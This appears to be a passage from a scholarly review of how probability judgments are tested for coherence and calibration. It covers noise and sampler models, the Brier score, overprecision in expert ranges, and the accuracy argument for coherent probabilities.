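The four weights sum to 1. For an expert without these biases, w₁ would be 1 and the other weights would be 0. The last two weights represent carryover from earlier answers. An expert may give a number close to the previous one, or may calculate a number that fits earlier answers, such as 0.4 for no rain because they have just said 0.6 for rain.

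The analyst estimates the belief and the weights together by asking about the same event more than once, with different sets of categories. Suppose, ignoring carryover and error for now, that an expert gives a 0.34 chance of a temperature below 10 degrees when the only other category is "10 or above". When the analyst splits the higher temperatures into three ranges, making four categories, the expert says 0.29. The equal split falls by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the answer falls by 0.05, so w₂ is 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2. The weight on the belief is therefore 0.8, and the belief is (0.34 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8, or 0.3.

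Carryover can hide this bias. If the expert remembers saying 0.34 and gives 0.32 the next time instead of 0.29, the same calculation puts w₂ at only 0.08. Estimating all four weights takes more questions, and because the answers contain random error, no set of values will fit every answer exactly. A report on the project in the research-grant database Grantome describes a weighted least-squares method for handling this. The method chooses the beliefs and weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and predicted answers, counting some gaps more heavily than others.

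The project tested the model on probabilities from students and a broader web survey, and found partition dependence and carryover for most questions and most people. Prava and colleagues found that the size of the biases depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same screen. Careful design reduced the biases but did not eliminate them. The "belief" the method recovers is the number that best fits the model, so its accuracy depends on the assumption that people combine these ingredients in a weighted average.

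Carryover from one answer to the next can undermine any test of coherence. If an analyst asks for the chance of rain and then immediately for the chance of no rain, an expert can subtract the first answer from 1 without thinking about the weather. The two answers will agree, but their agreement tests only the expert's arithmetic.

### When two groups disagree

Many experiments avoid carryover by giving each version of a question to a different group. This changes what a conflict between the answers can prove, as Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers illustrates. Its latest wave, in 2023, was still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Some randomly chosen respondents estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, and their median answer was 2047. Others estimated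 when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their median answer was 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. In the previous wave, a year earlier, the gap was 104 years. (The dates matter here only because they conflict.)

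Random assignment makes the groups similar, so a gap this large shows that the question affected the answers. It doesn't prove that any particular respondent was inconsistent, because the gap is between different people's answers. A respondent who saw both questions might have noticed the connection and given the same date twice. Respondents may also have taken the questions to mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and anyone who read the question that way could give a later date without being inconsistent. But the survey question was about when occupations would become automatable, which is a matter of capability.

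Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose nine people in ten rate a conjunction one percentage point below one of its parts, and the tenth rates it 40 points above. The conjunction's average is then about three points higher, though only one person in ten has made an error. Tversky and Kahneman first compared rankings of the Linda statements between groups, and then had the same people rank both statements. Only the second design can reveal a contradiction in an individual's answers.

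### How noise can produce a bias

Even when one person's answers conflict in the same direction every time, the cause may be random. Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability by counting cases in memory, and that they do so correctly except that they sometimes misread a case. Let P be the true share of remembered cases in which the event happened, and d the chance of misreading any one case. The person correctly counts a share 1 − d of the cases where it happened, and wrongly counts a share d of the others:

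average estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

Suppose d is 0.1, and a person remembers 300 days, of which 100 were sunny, 100 cloudy and 100 wet. On average, the person recognises 90 of the sunny days and misreads 20 of the other 200 as sunny. The estimated probability of a sunny day is therefore 110 out of 300, or about 0.367, instead of 0.333. The same happens for cloudy and wet days, so the three estimates sum to 1.1.

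Each misreading is random, but the total is too high because there are more non-sunny days to misread than sunny ones. Averaging a thousand of the person's answers would still give a total of 1.1. In this account, noise in memory produces an internal bias in the stated probabilities. With n equally likely outcomes, the sum is 1 + (n − 2)d, which is 1.2 for four outcomes and exactly 1 for two. The model therefore predicts, with no extra assumption, that the excess grows with the number of outcomes and that there is none for a pair of opposites.

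It also predicts that the bias should disappear from some combinations of answers. Every probability in the table below contributes an extra d if it is added and removes one if it is subtracted:

| Combination of answers | Value by the laws of probability | Average if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(B) − P(A but not B) | 0 | 0 |
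| P(A and B) + P(A but not B) − P(A) | 0 | 0.1 |
| P(A and B) + P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.2 |

Costello and Watts checked the first combination against the answers of 83 people who had judged the chances of Irish weather, such as "cloudy and cold". The participants made conjunction errors 49% of the time, but the combination averaged only 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 100. Costello and Watts then tested the other combinations in a new experiment with 66 students. The combinations that should leave one d gave similar averages, and those that should leave two gave averages about twice as large, as the model predicts.

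The evidence for perfect cancellation was weaker in this second experiment. The first combination averaged −3.90 and the second +3.82. Costello and Watts emphasise that the two together average −0.01, but only because the errors happen to have opposite signs. If all 594 values of each combination were independent, both averages would be more than three standard errors from zero. The values come from only 66 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, but the result still does not clearly support the model.

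The leftover amounts also give an estimate of d for each person, which is another measure of incoherence. Students with a higher d made more conjunction errors (a correlation of 0.57). Part of this correlation comes from how the two are measured, because an unusually high answer for "A and B" raises the estimate of d and also counts as a conjunction error.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same bias without any misreading. They suggest that people recall or imagine a small number of cases and sensibly distrust so small a sample. Someone who thinks of two days, both wet, should not conclude that rain is certain. If the event happens in S of N imagined cases, the estimate is:

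estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

The number β represents a prior belief that pulls every estimate towards 0.5. With a β of 1, if two days out of two were wet, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1. This adjustment makes estimates from small samples more accurate but introduces some incoherence.

The model also explains how people can, on average, give a conjunction a higher probability than its parts, if they imagine fewer cases for conjunctions because these are harder to think about. Suppose A has a true probability of 0.10, and A and B together have a probability of 0.08. With a β of 1, the average estimate for A is 0.18 if people imagine eight cases, while the average estimate for the conjunction is about 0.25 if they imagine three.

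With eight cases and a β of 1, the sampler's average estimate is 0.8P + 0.1, the same as in Costello and Watts's model with a d of 0.1. An expert who gives a weight of 0.2 to an equal split between two categories would produce the same average. Researchers therefore can't use average answers to yes-or-no questions to distinguish the three explanations. They can identify an equal split by changing the number of categories, n, because an equal split pulls estimates towards 1/n, not always towards 0.5.

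Researchers distinguish the noise model from the sampler by how much a person's answers vary when asked the same question repeatedly. In Costello and Watts's original noise model, the variation is the same for every probability. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in the sampler, the variation is greatest for probabilities near the middle of the scale and shrinks towards the ends. Zhu and colleagues favoured the sampler because of these patterns and people's conditional probabilities.

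### The newest tests

The election data are a problem for both models. Each predicts that the probabilities of an event and its opposite will average exactly 1, but 72.1% of the pairs in Huang and colleagues' study summed to more than 1. The simplest noise model is also hard to reconcile with how often participants rated a conjunction above both its parts. Even if a conjunction and its parts were all equally likely, independent noise of the same size would make the conjunction's estimate the highest only a third of the time, but this happened 36.7% of the time. Later versions of the noise model allow more noise for conjunctions, which raises this limit. Huang and colleagues also object that the noise model moves estimates towards 0.5 even for impossible events. With a d of 0.1, a person would on average estimate a 10% chance that a flying cat made of cheese is outside the house.

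The cancelling combinations did better. Huang and colleagues found no systematic departure from zero for the first two in the table, although their participants made more conjunction errors than Costello and Watts's. This is weak evidence for noise in particular, because the combinations cancel any distortion that multiplies every probability by the same number and then adds a constant. A person whose answers average 0.8P + 0.15 would pass both tests and still give rain and no rain a total of 1.1. The sum for an event and its opposite is more revealing, and the participants' sums suggest a general upward bias on top of any pull towards 0.5.

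Huang and colleagues fitted their data better with their own model, the quantum sequential sampler. It uses probability rules from quantum theory, so a judgment about two events can depend on which one the person considers first. It also adds a process that turns beliefs into answers and can push all of them upwards. Imannezhad and colleagues, who share an author with the original study, call it the best available joint explanation of the data. But the upward push comes from an adjustable number in the answering process, not from the quantum rules. The model can therefore reproduce the excess, but it doesn't explain why the separate probabilities people gave Biden and Trump in the same state so often added up to more than 1.

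## External bias: how error against the facts is found and measured

Someone who gives Biden a 0.7 chance of winning Ohio and Trump a 0.5 chance has set at least one of the two probabilities too high. Trump's win there doesn't show which. A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 1, although it can cast doubt on others close to 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives an event one chance in a thousand and it happens, a mistaken forecast is usually a more plausible explanation than a rare coincidence.

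A series of forecasts is a stronger test than a single forecast. If a forecaster gives 0.9 to each of ten independent events and seven of them happen, that is only weak evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster would see seven or fewer happen about 7% of the time. If only 70 out of 100 such events happen, chance is not a plausible explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would see 70 or fewer happen less than once in a million series.

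This calculation works only if the events are independent. Suppose an economist gives each of 100 industries a 0.9 chance of growing next year. A recession would hit most of them together, so these are closer to one forecast than to 100. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they think the events are independent.

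A large set of answers can also mislead if many people answered the same few questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If most people choose Ireland, asking 1,000 of them will produce hundreds of errors from one deceptive question.

### Calibration curves

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst collects many of a person's stated probabilities for events whose outcomes the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst sorts the probabilities into groups, such as 0.60 to 0.69, and calculates the share of events in each group that happened. The curve plots that share against the group's average stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated person the curve is a diagonal line, because events given a probability of 0.6 happen 60% of the time. Where the curve runs below the diagonal, the person's probabilities are too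 high. If the probabilities are too extreme, meaning too close to 0 or 1, the curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right.

W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published an early record of this kind in 1906. He graded his confidence in each of 1,951 weather predictions. Those he considered almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the doubtful ones 78.7%. His more confident predictions came true more often, but he used verbal grades instead of probabilities, so we can't tell from the record whether he was calibrated.

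A calibration curve can also be wrong because the question was unclear. For a year, forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, gave probabilities of precipitation, but it was unclear whether they meant to count traces of less than a hundredth of an inch. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted, but looked too high if they did not. The twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces did not count, but looked too low if they did.

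Reporting errors can also distort a curve. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain or snow that were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest the forecasters were hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella they don't need than about being caught in the rain without one.

Pooling several people's answers can hide their individual biases. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, analysed an experiment in which 11 people watched coloured rings come out of a virtual box and kept estimating the chance that the next would be green. The proportion of green rings changed from time to time without warning. The group's median estimate closely followed the true probability. But each person had made 10,000 estimates, enough to show that some people's estimates were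 consistently too close to 0.5 and others' were too extreme.

Many experiments use quiz questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The participant picks one and states the probability that it is right, from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Researchers subtract the share of correct answers from the average stated probability, and call a positive difference overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. In a 1962 experiment by the psychologist Oskamp, 28 undergraduates looked at personality-test profiles and judged whether each of 200 men was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. Their average confidence was 78% and they were right 70% of the time, so they were overconfident by 8 percentage points.

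### The three parts of the Brier score

The average Brier score measures accuracy, but a forecaster can get a bad score for several reasons. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, the formula is:

average Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration penalty − resolution

Let b be the base rate, the share of all days on which it rained. Sort the days into groups with the same stated probability, r, and let g be the share of days in a group on which it rained. Then, averaging over all days:

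- base uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- calibration penalty = average of (r − g)²
- resolution = average of (g − b)²

Base uncertainty depends on how often it rains, not on the forecaster. It is 0.25 where it rains on half the days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. The calibration penalty measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

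Four hypothetical forecasters work in a place where it rains on half the days. Ana and Ben cannot tell which days are more likely to have rain. Carla and Dev can divide the days into two equal groups, one with rain on 80% of days and the other with rain on 20%.

| Forecaster | Base uncertainty | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says 2/3 every day | 0.25 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.278 |
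| Ben says 1/2 every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Carla says 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Dev says 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Ana's penalty is (2/3 − 1/2)², or about 0.028. Ben has no penalty because he always states the base rate. Dev is overconfident but still far more useful than Ben. An analyst who knew Dev's record could remove the penalty by changing each 0.9 to 0.8 and each 0.1 to 0.2, but no such adjustment would give Ben's forecasts any resolution.

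The calibration penalty has two weaknesses as a measure of external bias. Squaring the gaps removes their sign, so the penalty doesn't show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. Chance also raises the penalty, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If such a forecaster says 0.7 on ten days, the share of wet days usually won't be exactly 70%, and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10, or 0.021, which is almost as large as Ana's. With 1,000 forecasts it shrinks to about 0.0002.

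### Ranges that are too narrow

For ranges, the analyst counts surprises, which are true values that fall outside the stated range, and expects about 2% of them for 98% ranges. In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa circulated a paper, then unpublished, on the ranges that students gave for unknown quantities. Most of the students were at Harvard Business School, and all knew the basics of decision analysis. Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate the results:

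| Ends of the range | Surprises expected | Surprises observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.001 and 0.999 fractiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | No set figure | 38% |

Different students answered each version, and their surprise rates were similar even though the instructions asked for very different degrees of certainty. The students seem to have treated all four versions as a request for a fairly low number and a fairly high one.

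Two further groups gave 1,670 sets of fractiles before any training. The truth fell outside their 98% ranges 39% of the time instead of 2%, and between their 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles only 33% of the time instead of 50%. If their errors followed a bell curve, the 98% ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the truth as often as they should, and the 50% ranges about 1.6 times as wide. The error was therefore worst at the extremes, which often matter most to a decision maker.

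Later studies found much the same. Lichtenstein and colleagues' review puts typical surprise rates for 98% ranges at 20% to 50%, and Kahneman and Tversky put them above 25%. In a 1973 study, 31 people's 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time, even though they were given extensive historical figures with each question. For example, those forecasting the consumer price index for December 1970 saw its quarterly values from March 1962 to June 1970. For 11 of the 14 questions, using the lowest and highest past figures as the range would have produced no surprises.

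Psychologists now call this fault overprecision. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish it from overestimation, which is thinking one's performance is better than it is, and overplacement, which is wrongly thinking it is better than other people's. They conclude that overprecision is the most persistent of the three. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues report that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. They describe people as putting too much probability close to their favoured answer.

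Kahneman and Tversky propose four causes. One is that people don't allow enough for weak evidence, which also makes their best guesses too extreme. For example, New Delhi is about as far from Peking as London is from Tel Aviv, but the people they questioned knew much less about the Asian route. These people gave wider ranges for it, but not wide enough. The true distance fell outside their range 28% of the time for the Asian route and 15% of the time for the other.

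People also draw too much confidence from consistent evidence. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' class standing from their first-year grades. People made about the same prediction from a single B as from an A in one course and a C in another, but they were much more confident when they had only the B. Their greater confidence is hard to justify, because two grades provide more information than one.

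Unstated assumptions also make ranges too narrow. An expert forecasting a company's revenue usually assumes normal conditions and leaves out war or a depression, so the range covers only part of the uncertainty. Finally, people tend to start from a best guess and move too little from it when choosing the ends of the range, which psychologists call anchoring. It is unclear how much each cause contributes, because any of them would produce the same narrow ranges.

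### Why weather forecasters do better

Professional weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In two experiments, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked forecasters for ranges that should contain the next day's high temperature 75% of the time. The temperature fell outside 27% of the ranges in one experiment and 21% in the other, close to the ideal 25%. The forecasters missed with their 75% ranges less often than most of Alpert and Raiffa's students missed with their 98% ranges.

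Forecasts of rain were also good. The US Weather Bureau collected probabilities from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. The average gap between the stated probability of rain and how often it rained was only 0.03 for the first of the three forecast periods and 0.05 for the last.

Kahneman and Tversky attribute this success to repetition and feedback. A forecaster sees similar patterns of pressure, cloud and wind many times, and soon learns what followed each one. The forecaster can then judge a probability by recalling how often such a pattern brought rain, and people judge frequencies fairly accurately. Few other experts face similar situations so often.

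But feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough for good calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an expert who predicted attendance at two local cinemas for 175 films or double bills over more than a year and learned the result each time. The expert's calibration improved only in the first few days, and the ranges that should have contained half the results contained 37% of them. This may be because films differ from one another more than rainy mornings do.

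Weather forecasters also do worse when the task changes. In a 1971 study, 28 participants forecast average temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the group's 98% ranges. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters were overconfident too when they had to state the probability that the temperature would be within a fixed distance of their best guess, instead of choosing the ends of a range. Experts' good calibration seems specific to the task they have practised and may not carry over even to a closely related one.

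### Economists and other working experts

Professional economists also forecast the same quantities every quarter for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They divide their probability among ranges of growth or inflation, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports Campbell and Moore's analysis of 16,559 of these forecasts, made since 1968. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

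*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, analyzes the same survey from 1982 to 2022 and finds less uniform results. It compares the squared error of each forecast with the variance implied by the forecaster's own probabilities. The ratio should average 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead it averaged between 2 and 4, so typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead it averaged below 1, so the economists were slightly too cautious.

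The margins of error were wide. The inflation results were compatible with perfect calibration at every horizon, and overconfidence about growth was statistically clear only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. The problem is again that the forecasts are not independent. Nearly every economist failed to foresee the pandemic of 2020, so thousands of forecasts may provide evidence about only a few dozen separate events. Campbell and Moore's 30-point gap is too large to dismiss, but it is less precise than a sample of 16,559 would suggest.

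In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) break each of these economists' forecast revisions into parts, using a large set of public information that was available to the forecasters. They trace the biases to excessive trust in private information. This resembles Kahneman and Tversky's first cause, relying too heavily on weak evidence.

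Good forecasters can also look biased because of their incentives. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts of events that have a fixed date, such as elections, with forecasts of events whose timing can vary, such as resignations. The forecasters were well calibrated on fixed-date events, apart from a slight tendency to stay too close to 50%. But when an event with variable timing had an expected probability of 70%, they gave it 79% on average. The paper attributes the nine extra points to the forecasters' time preferences and concludes that they misreported what they expected.

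### Whether the questions were fair

Some psychologists argue that overconfidence in quizzes comes from the choice of questions. Most people are surprised to learn that Rome is further north than New York, because they assume that the city with the warmer climate is further south. That rule works for most pairs of cities, but quiz writers like exceptions, so a quiz may contain far more of them than everyday life does. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed in 1991 that people's confidence matches how often their rules work in general, and that overconfidence should disappear if researchers choose questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large German cities.

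Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this by collecting the results of 130 independent groups of participants who had answered two-choice general knowledge questions:

| | Selected questions (95 groups) | Randomly sampled questions (35 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

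Average confidence was the same for both kinds of question, as Gigerenzer's theory predicts. The difference was in how often people were right.

In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and colleagues argued that people are usually less overconfident on randomly sampled questions because those questions tend to be easier. When Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had more people, participants were 75% confident but only 68% correct. Brenner and colleagues also cite about 25 sets of results from randomly sampled questions. All five sets in which people got 65% or fewer right showed overconfidence, by an average of 7 percentage points, and all four in which they got more than 78% right showed underconfidence.

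Juslin and colleagues compared selected and randomly sampled questions of equal difficulty. Where people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 points for the randomly sampled ones. The choice of questions therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is equal, but it explains only about half of the overconfidence on hard questions. Harvey (1997) also concludes that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct the selection of questions.

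The objection is weaker outside the laboratory, where nobody picks the questions to be tricky. Brenner and colleagues cite overconfidence among doctors diagnosing pneumonia, economists forecasting recessions and amateur bridge players predicting whether they would make their contracts.

Gigerenzer also objected that a person's confidence in one answer and the share of answers that are right are different kinds of quantity. People answer differently when asked about frequencies. In one study, psychology students had an average confidence of 81% and got 72% of answers right, but estimated that they had got only 63% right. Brenner and colleagues reply that experimenters tell participants to use the scale so that, for example, 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. A client whose lawyer is "99%" sure of winning would also have reason to complain if only 75% of such cases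 succeeded.

They then tested whether the difference came from the scale or from the evidence people use. Stanford students read a short personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive". Some predicted how one person with that profile had answered questions such as "Do you enjoy gambling?", while others estimated the percentage of all such people who had given each answer. The two groups gave almost identical numbers, and both were overconfident, with average confidence of 72.1% and accuracy of 59.6%. Asking about frequencies therefore does not correct overconfidence when people use the same evidence they would use to judge a single case.

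### Hard and easy questions

The disputed hard–easy effect is the finding that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The change from overconfidence to underconfidence usually comes where they get about 75% right. Oskamp's participants also showed the effect, as they were right 87% of the time on the easiest profiles but only 83% confident.

Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the hard–easy effect is an artefact of measurement. Confidence on a two-choice question can only range from 50% to 100%, so someone who gets half the answers right can't be underconfident, and someone who gets them all right can't be overconfident. Any random error in how people use the scale will therefore push the results towards the hard–easy effect.

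The way the overconfidence score is calculated adds to the problem. Suppose four people are all 75% confident and would all get 75% right in the long run. On a short quiz, luck might give two of them 80% and the other two 70%. The first two would look underconfident by 5 points and seem to have found the quiz easy, while the other two would look overconfident by 5 points and seem to have found it hard. The effect appears even though nobody is biased, because the same quiz score is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence.

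Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for these two problems. Before the correction, overconfidence rose by about 6 points for every 10-point fall in the share of correct answers. Afterwards it rose by only 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. They admit that combining the corrections also combines their assumptions. Their conclusion covers only general knowledge questions with two possible answers, which are very different from a forecast of next year's inflation.

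### The same data, overconfident and underconfident

Random error can make the same judgments look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the direction of the analysis. Erev et al. (1994) found this when they reanalysed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*.

A simple case shows how. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of day, with a 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 chance of rain. A forecaster states the right number half the time. Otherwise the answer slips one step up or down, with equal probability, except that it can't go below 0.1 or above 0.9. Over 500 days:

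- On the 100 days with a true chance of 0.9, the forecaster says 0.9 on 75 days and 0.7 on 25. The average is 0.85, so the forecaster looks underconfident.
- On the 100 days when the forecaster says 0.9, the true chance is 0.9 on 75 days and 0.7 on 25. It rains on 85% of them, so the forecaster looks overconfident.

Both calculations are correct. Studies that start from known probabilities, such as the proportion of red chips in a bag, tend to use the first and find caution. Calibration studies use the second and find overconfidence. Erev et al. reproduced both patterns with a general model in which random error shifts people's answers away from their true judgments.

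Brenner and colleagues reply that the direction of analysis does not affect the simplest measure, which is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Harvey adds that critics who blame random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists set out to explain.

The simple measure guards well against noise, but not completely. Suppose the same forecaster has to choose between rain and no rain each day and state a confidence of at least 50%. Average confidence is 74%, but the forecaster is right on only 72% of days. The 2-point gap comes from days with an even chance of rain, when an error makes the forecaster favour one outcome although both are equally likely. Noise of this size would explain little of the 12.5-point gap in Brenner and colleagues' experiment, though larger errors would explain more.

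### Objections to the studies of ranges

Random error in an expert's best guess can also make ranges miss. If that error is as large as the uncertainty the range allows for, a correctly calculated 98% range will miss about 10% of the time (assuming bell curves). Juslin and colleagues cite experiments in which random error accounted for most of the extra overconfidence that people show with ranges, while anchoring contributed modestly. But for the range to miss 25% of the time, the random error would have to be nearly 1.8 times as large as the uncertainty the range allows for. An expert who makes no allowance for that much error is too sure of their guesses, even if the error is random.

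Another objection is that participants have little reason to give honest ranges. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out that rewarding narrow ranges encourages people to make them too narrow, while people can exploit a reward for being right 90% of the time by giving nine ranges so wide that they cannot miss and one that is absurd. A better rule for 90% ranges sets a penalty equal to the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which it misses. People minimise their expected penalty under this rule by stating the range they believe. But many of the classic studies used no such rule, so some of the narrowness they found may come from participants trying to sound informative.

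*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* avoids the problem by not using ranges. Participants estimated a quantity under varying penalties for guessing too high or too low. Someone unsure of their estimate should move it well away from the mistake with the larger penalty, just as a traveller unsure of the traffic leaves early for a flight. Participants moved their estimates less than their actual knowledge justified, so they behaved as if they knew more than they did.

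However, different measures of overprecision can give different results for the same person. Li (2024) compared several of them using baseball forecasts, pattern puzzles and guesses of weight, and found that they correlated less than they should if they all measured the same thing. Li suggests that overconfidence depends more on the situation and how researchers ask the question than on a person's character. So if an expert's temperature ranges are half as wide as they should be, an analyst can't assume that doubling the expert's rainfall ranges will correct them.

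## Whether consistency makes judgments more accurate

Finding external bias takes a long record of outcomes, which experts on wars or new technologies rarely have, but an analyst can check coherence on the day of the interview. If coherent people are also more accurate, this check can help a decision maker choose whom to believe. If removing inconsistencies makes forecasts more accurate, analysts can also improve them before anyone knows the outcome. But coherent people may be more accurate simply because they know more, in which case removing inconsistencies from someone's forecasts may not improve them.

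### The betting argument

The best-known argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities expose a person to a guaranteed loss. For example, a bettor can be sure of winning 10p from a forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. De Finetti held that nobody should accept a loss they could avoid, so a person's probabilities should be coherent.

One objection is that experts can decline to bet. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal an existing fault. Two tickets that together pay exactly £1 are worth £1, but the forecaster prices the pair at 90p.

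Even so, avoiding a certain loss is a low standard. The man who gives his lottery ticket a 0.9 chance of winning is coherent, so no bettor can guarantee a profit from him. But he would pay 90p for a bet that returns £1 if he wins the lottery, and he would almost certainly lose the 90p.

### The accuracy argument

De Finetti also gave a version of the argument in which the penalty is a score instead of money. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain that both versions lead to the same concept of coherence. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce developed the idea into an argument about accuracy alone, with no appeal to bets. It has four premises:

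- A person's probabilities should be as close as possible to the truth, which is 1 for events that happen and 0 for events that don't.
- The right measure of closeness is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, added up over all the events.
- For every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. No coherent set can be beaten in this way.
- It is irrational to hold a set of probabilities if another set is certain to be more accurate.

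If all four premises are true, a rational person's probabilities must be coherent. The third premise is a theorem, which de Finetti proved for squared error. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves it for every continuous proper scoring rule.

The table applies this to the forecaster's answers. Each total is the Brier score for rain plus the Brier score for no rain, and a lower total is better.

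| Rain | No rain | Total if it rains | Total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |

The forecaster's incoherent answers are in the top row. The coherent answers 0.65 and 0.35 score 0.005 better whether it rains or not.

The reason is clear on a graph with the probability of rain on the horizontal axis and the probability of no rain on the vertical axis. The coherent answers form a straight line between (1, 0), where it rains, and (0, 1), where it stays dry. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecaster's answers to the point for what actually happens. The answers (0.60, 0.30) lie off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.65, 0.35). Moving the answers to that point brings them closer to both ends of the line.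 By Pythagoras's theorem, the total score improves by the squared length of the move, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, whether or not it rains.

Predd and colleagues use the same idea for any number of events, with a different measure of distance for each scoring rule. In one example, a person gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another that must happen if the first does. These could be rain tomorrow morning and rain at any time tomorrow. The nearest coherent answers are 0.75 for both. They reduce the total squared error by 0.08 if it rains in the morning or not at all, and by 0.48 if it rains only later in the day.

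### What the theorem leaves open

The guaranteed improvement is often tiny. Suppose an expert gives probabilities to n events, exactly one of which must happen, and the total differs from 1 by g. Spreading the correction equally improves the summed Brier score by g²/n, as long as no probability falls below 0 or rises above 1. For the four causes of death whose probabilities totalled 0.95, the gain is only about 0.0006. In the rain example, it is 0.0025 per forecast. The hypothetical forecaster Carla, who could tell which days were more likely to be wet, scored 0.09 better per forecast than Ben, who could not, a difference 36 times as large as the gain from coherence in the rain example.

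The improvement is also guaranteed only for the total score, not for each answer. If it stays dry, raising the probability of rain from 0.60 to 0.65 worsens the score for that answer from 0.36 to about 0.42. A decision maker who uses only the probability of rain therefore has no guarantee of a better forecast.

Only a narrow range of coherent answers is guaranteed to score better than the forecaster's incoherent pair. The probability of rain has to be between about 0.646 and 0.652 for the total to improve whether or not it rains. Keeping one of the forecaster's answers and changing the other gives either 0.60 and 0.40 or 0.70 and 0.30, and each of these pairs does better in one kind of weather and worse in the other. The answers 0.35 and 0.65 are also coherent, but if it rains they score 0.845, far worse than the incoherent pair's 0.25. The theorem compares each incoherent set only with particular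 coherent alternatives, so it gives no reason to expect every coherent forecaster to be more accurate than every incoherent one.

### Objections to the premises

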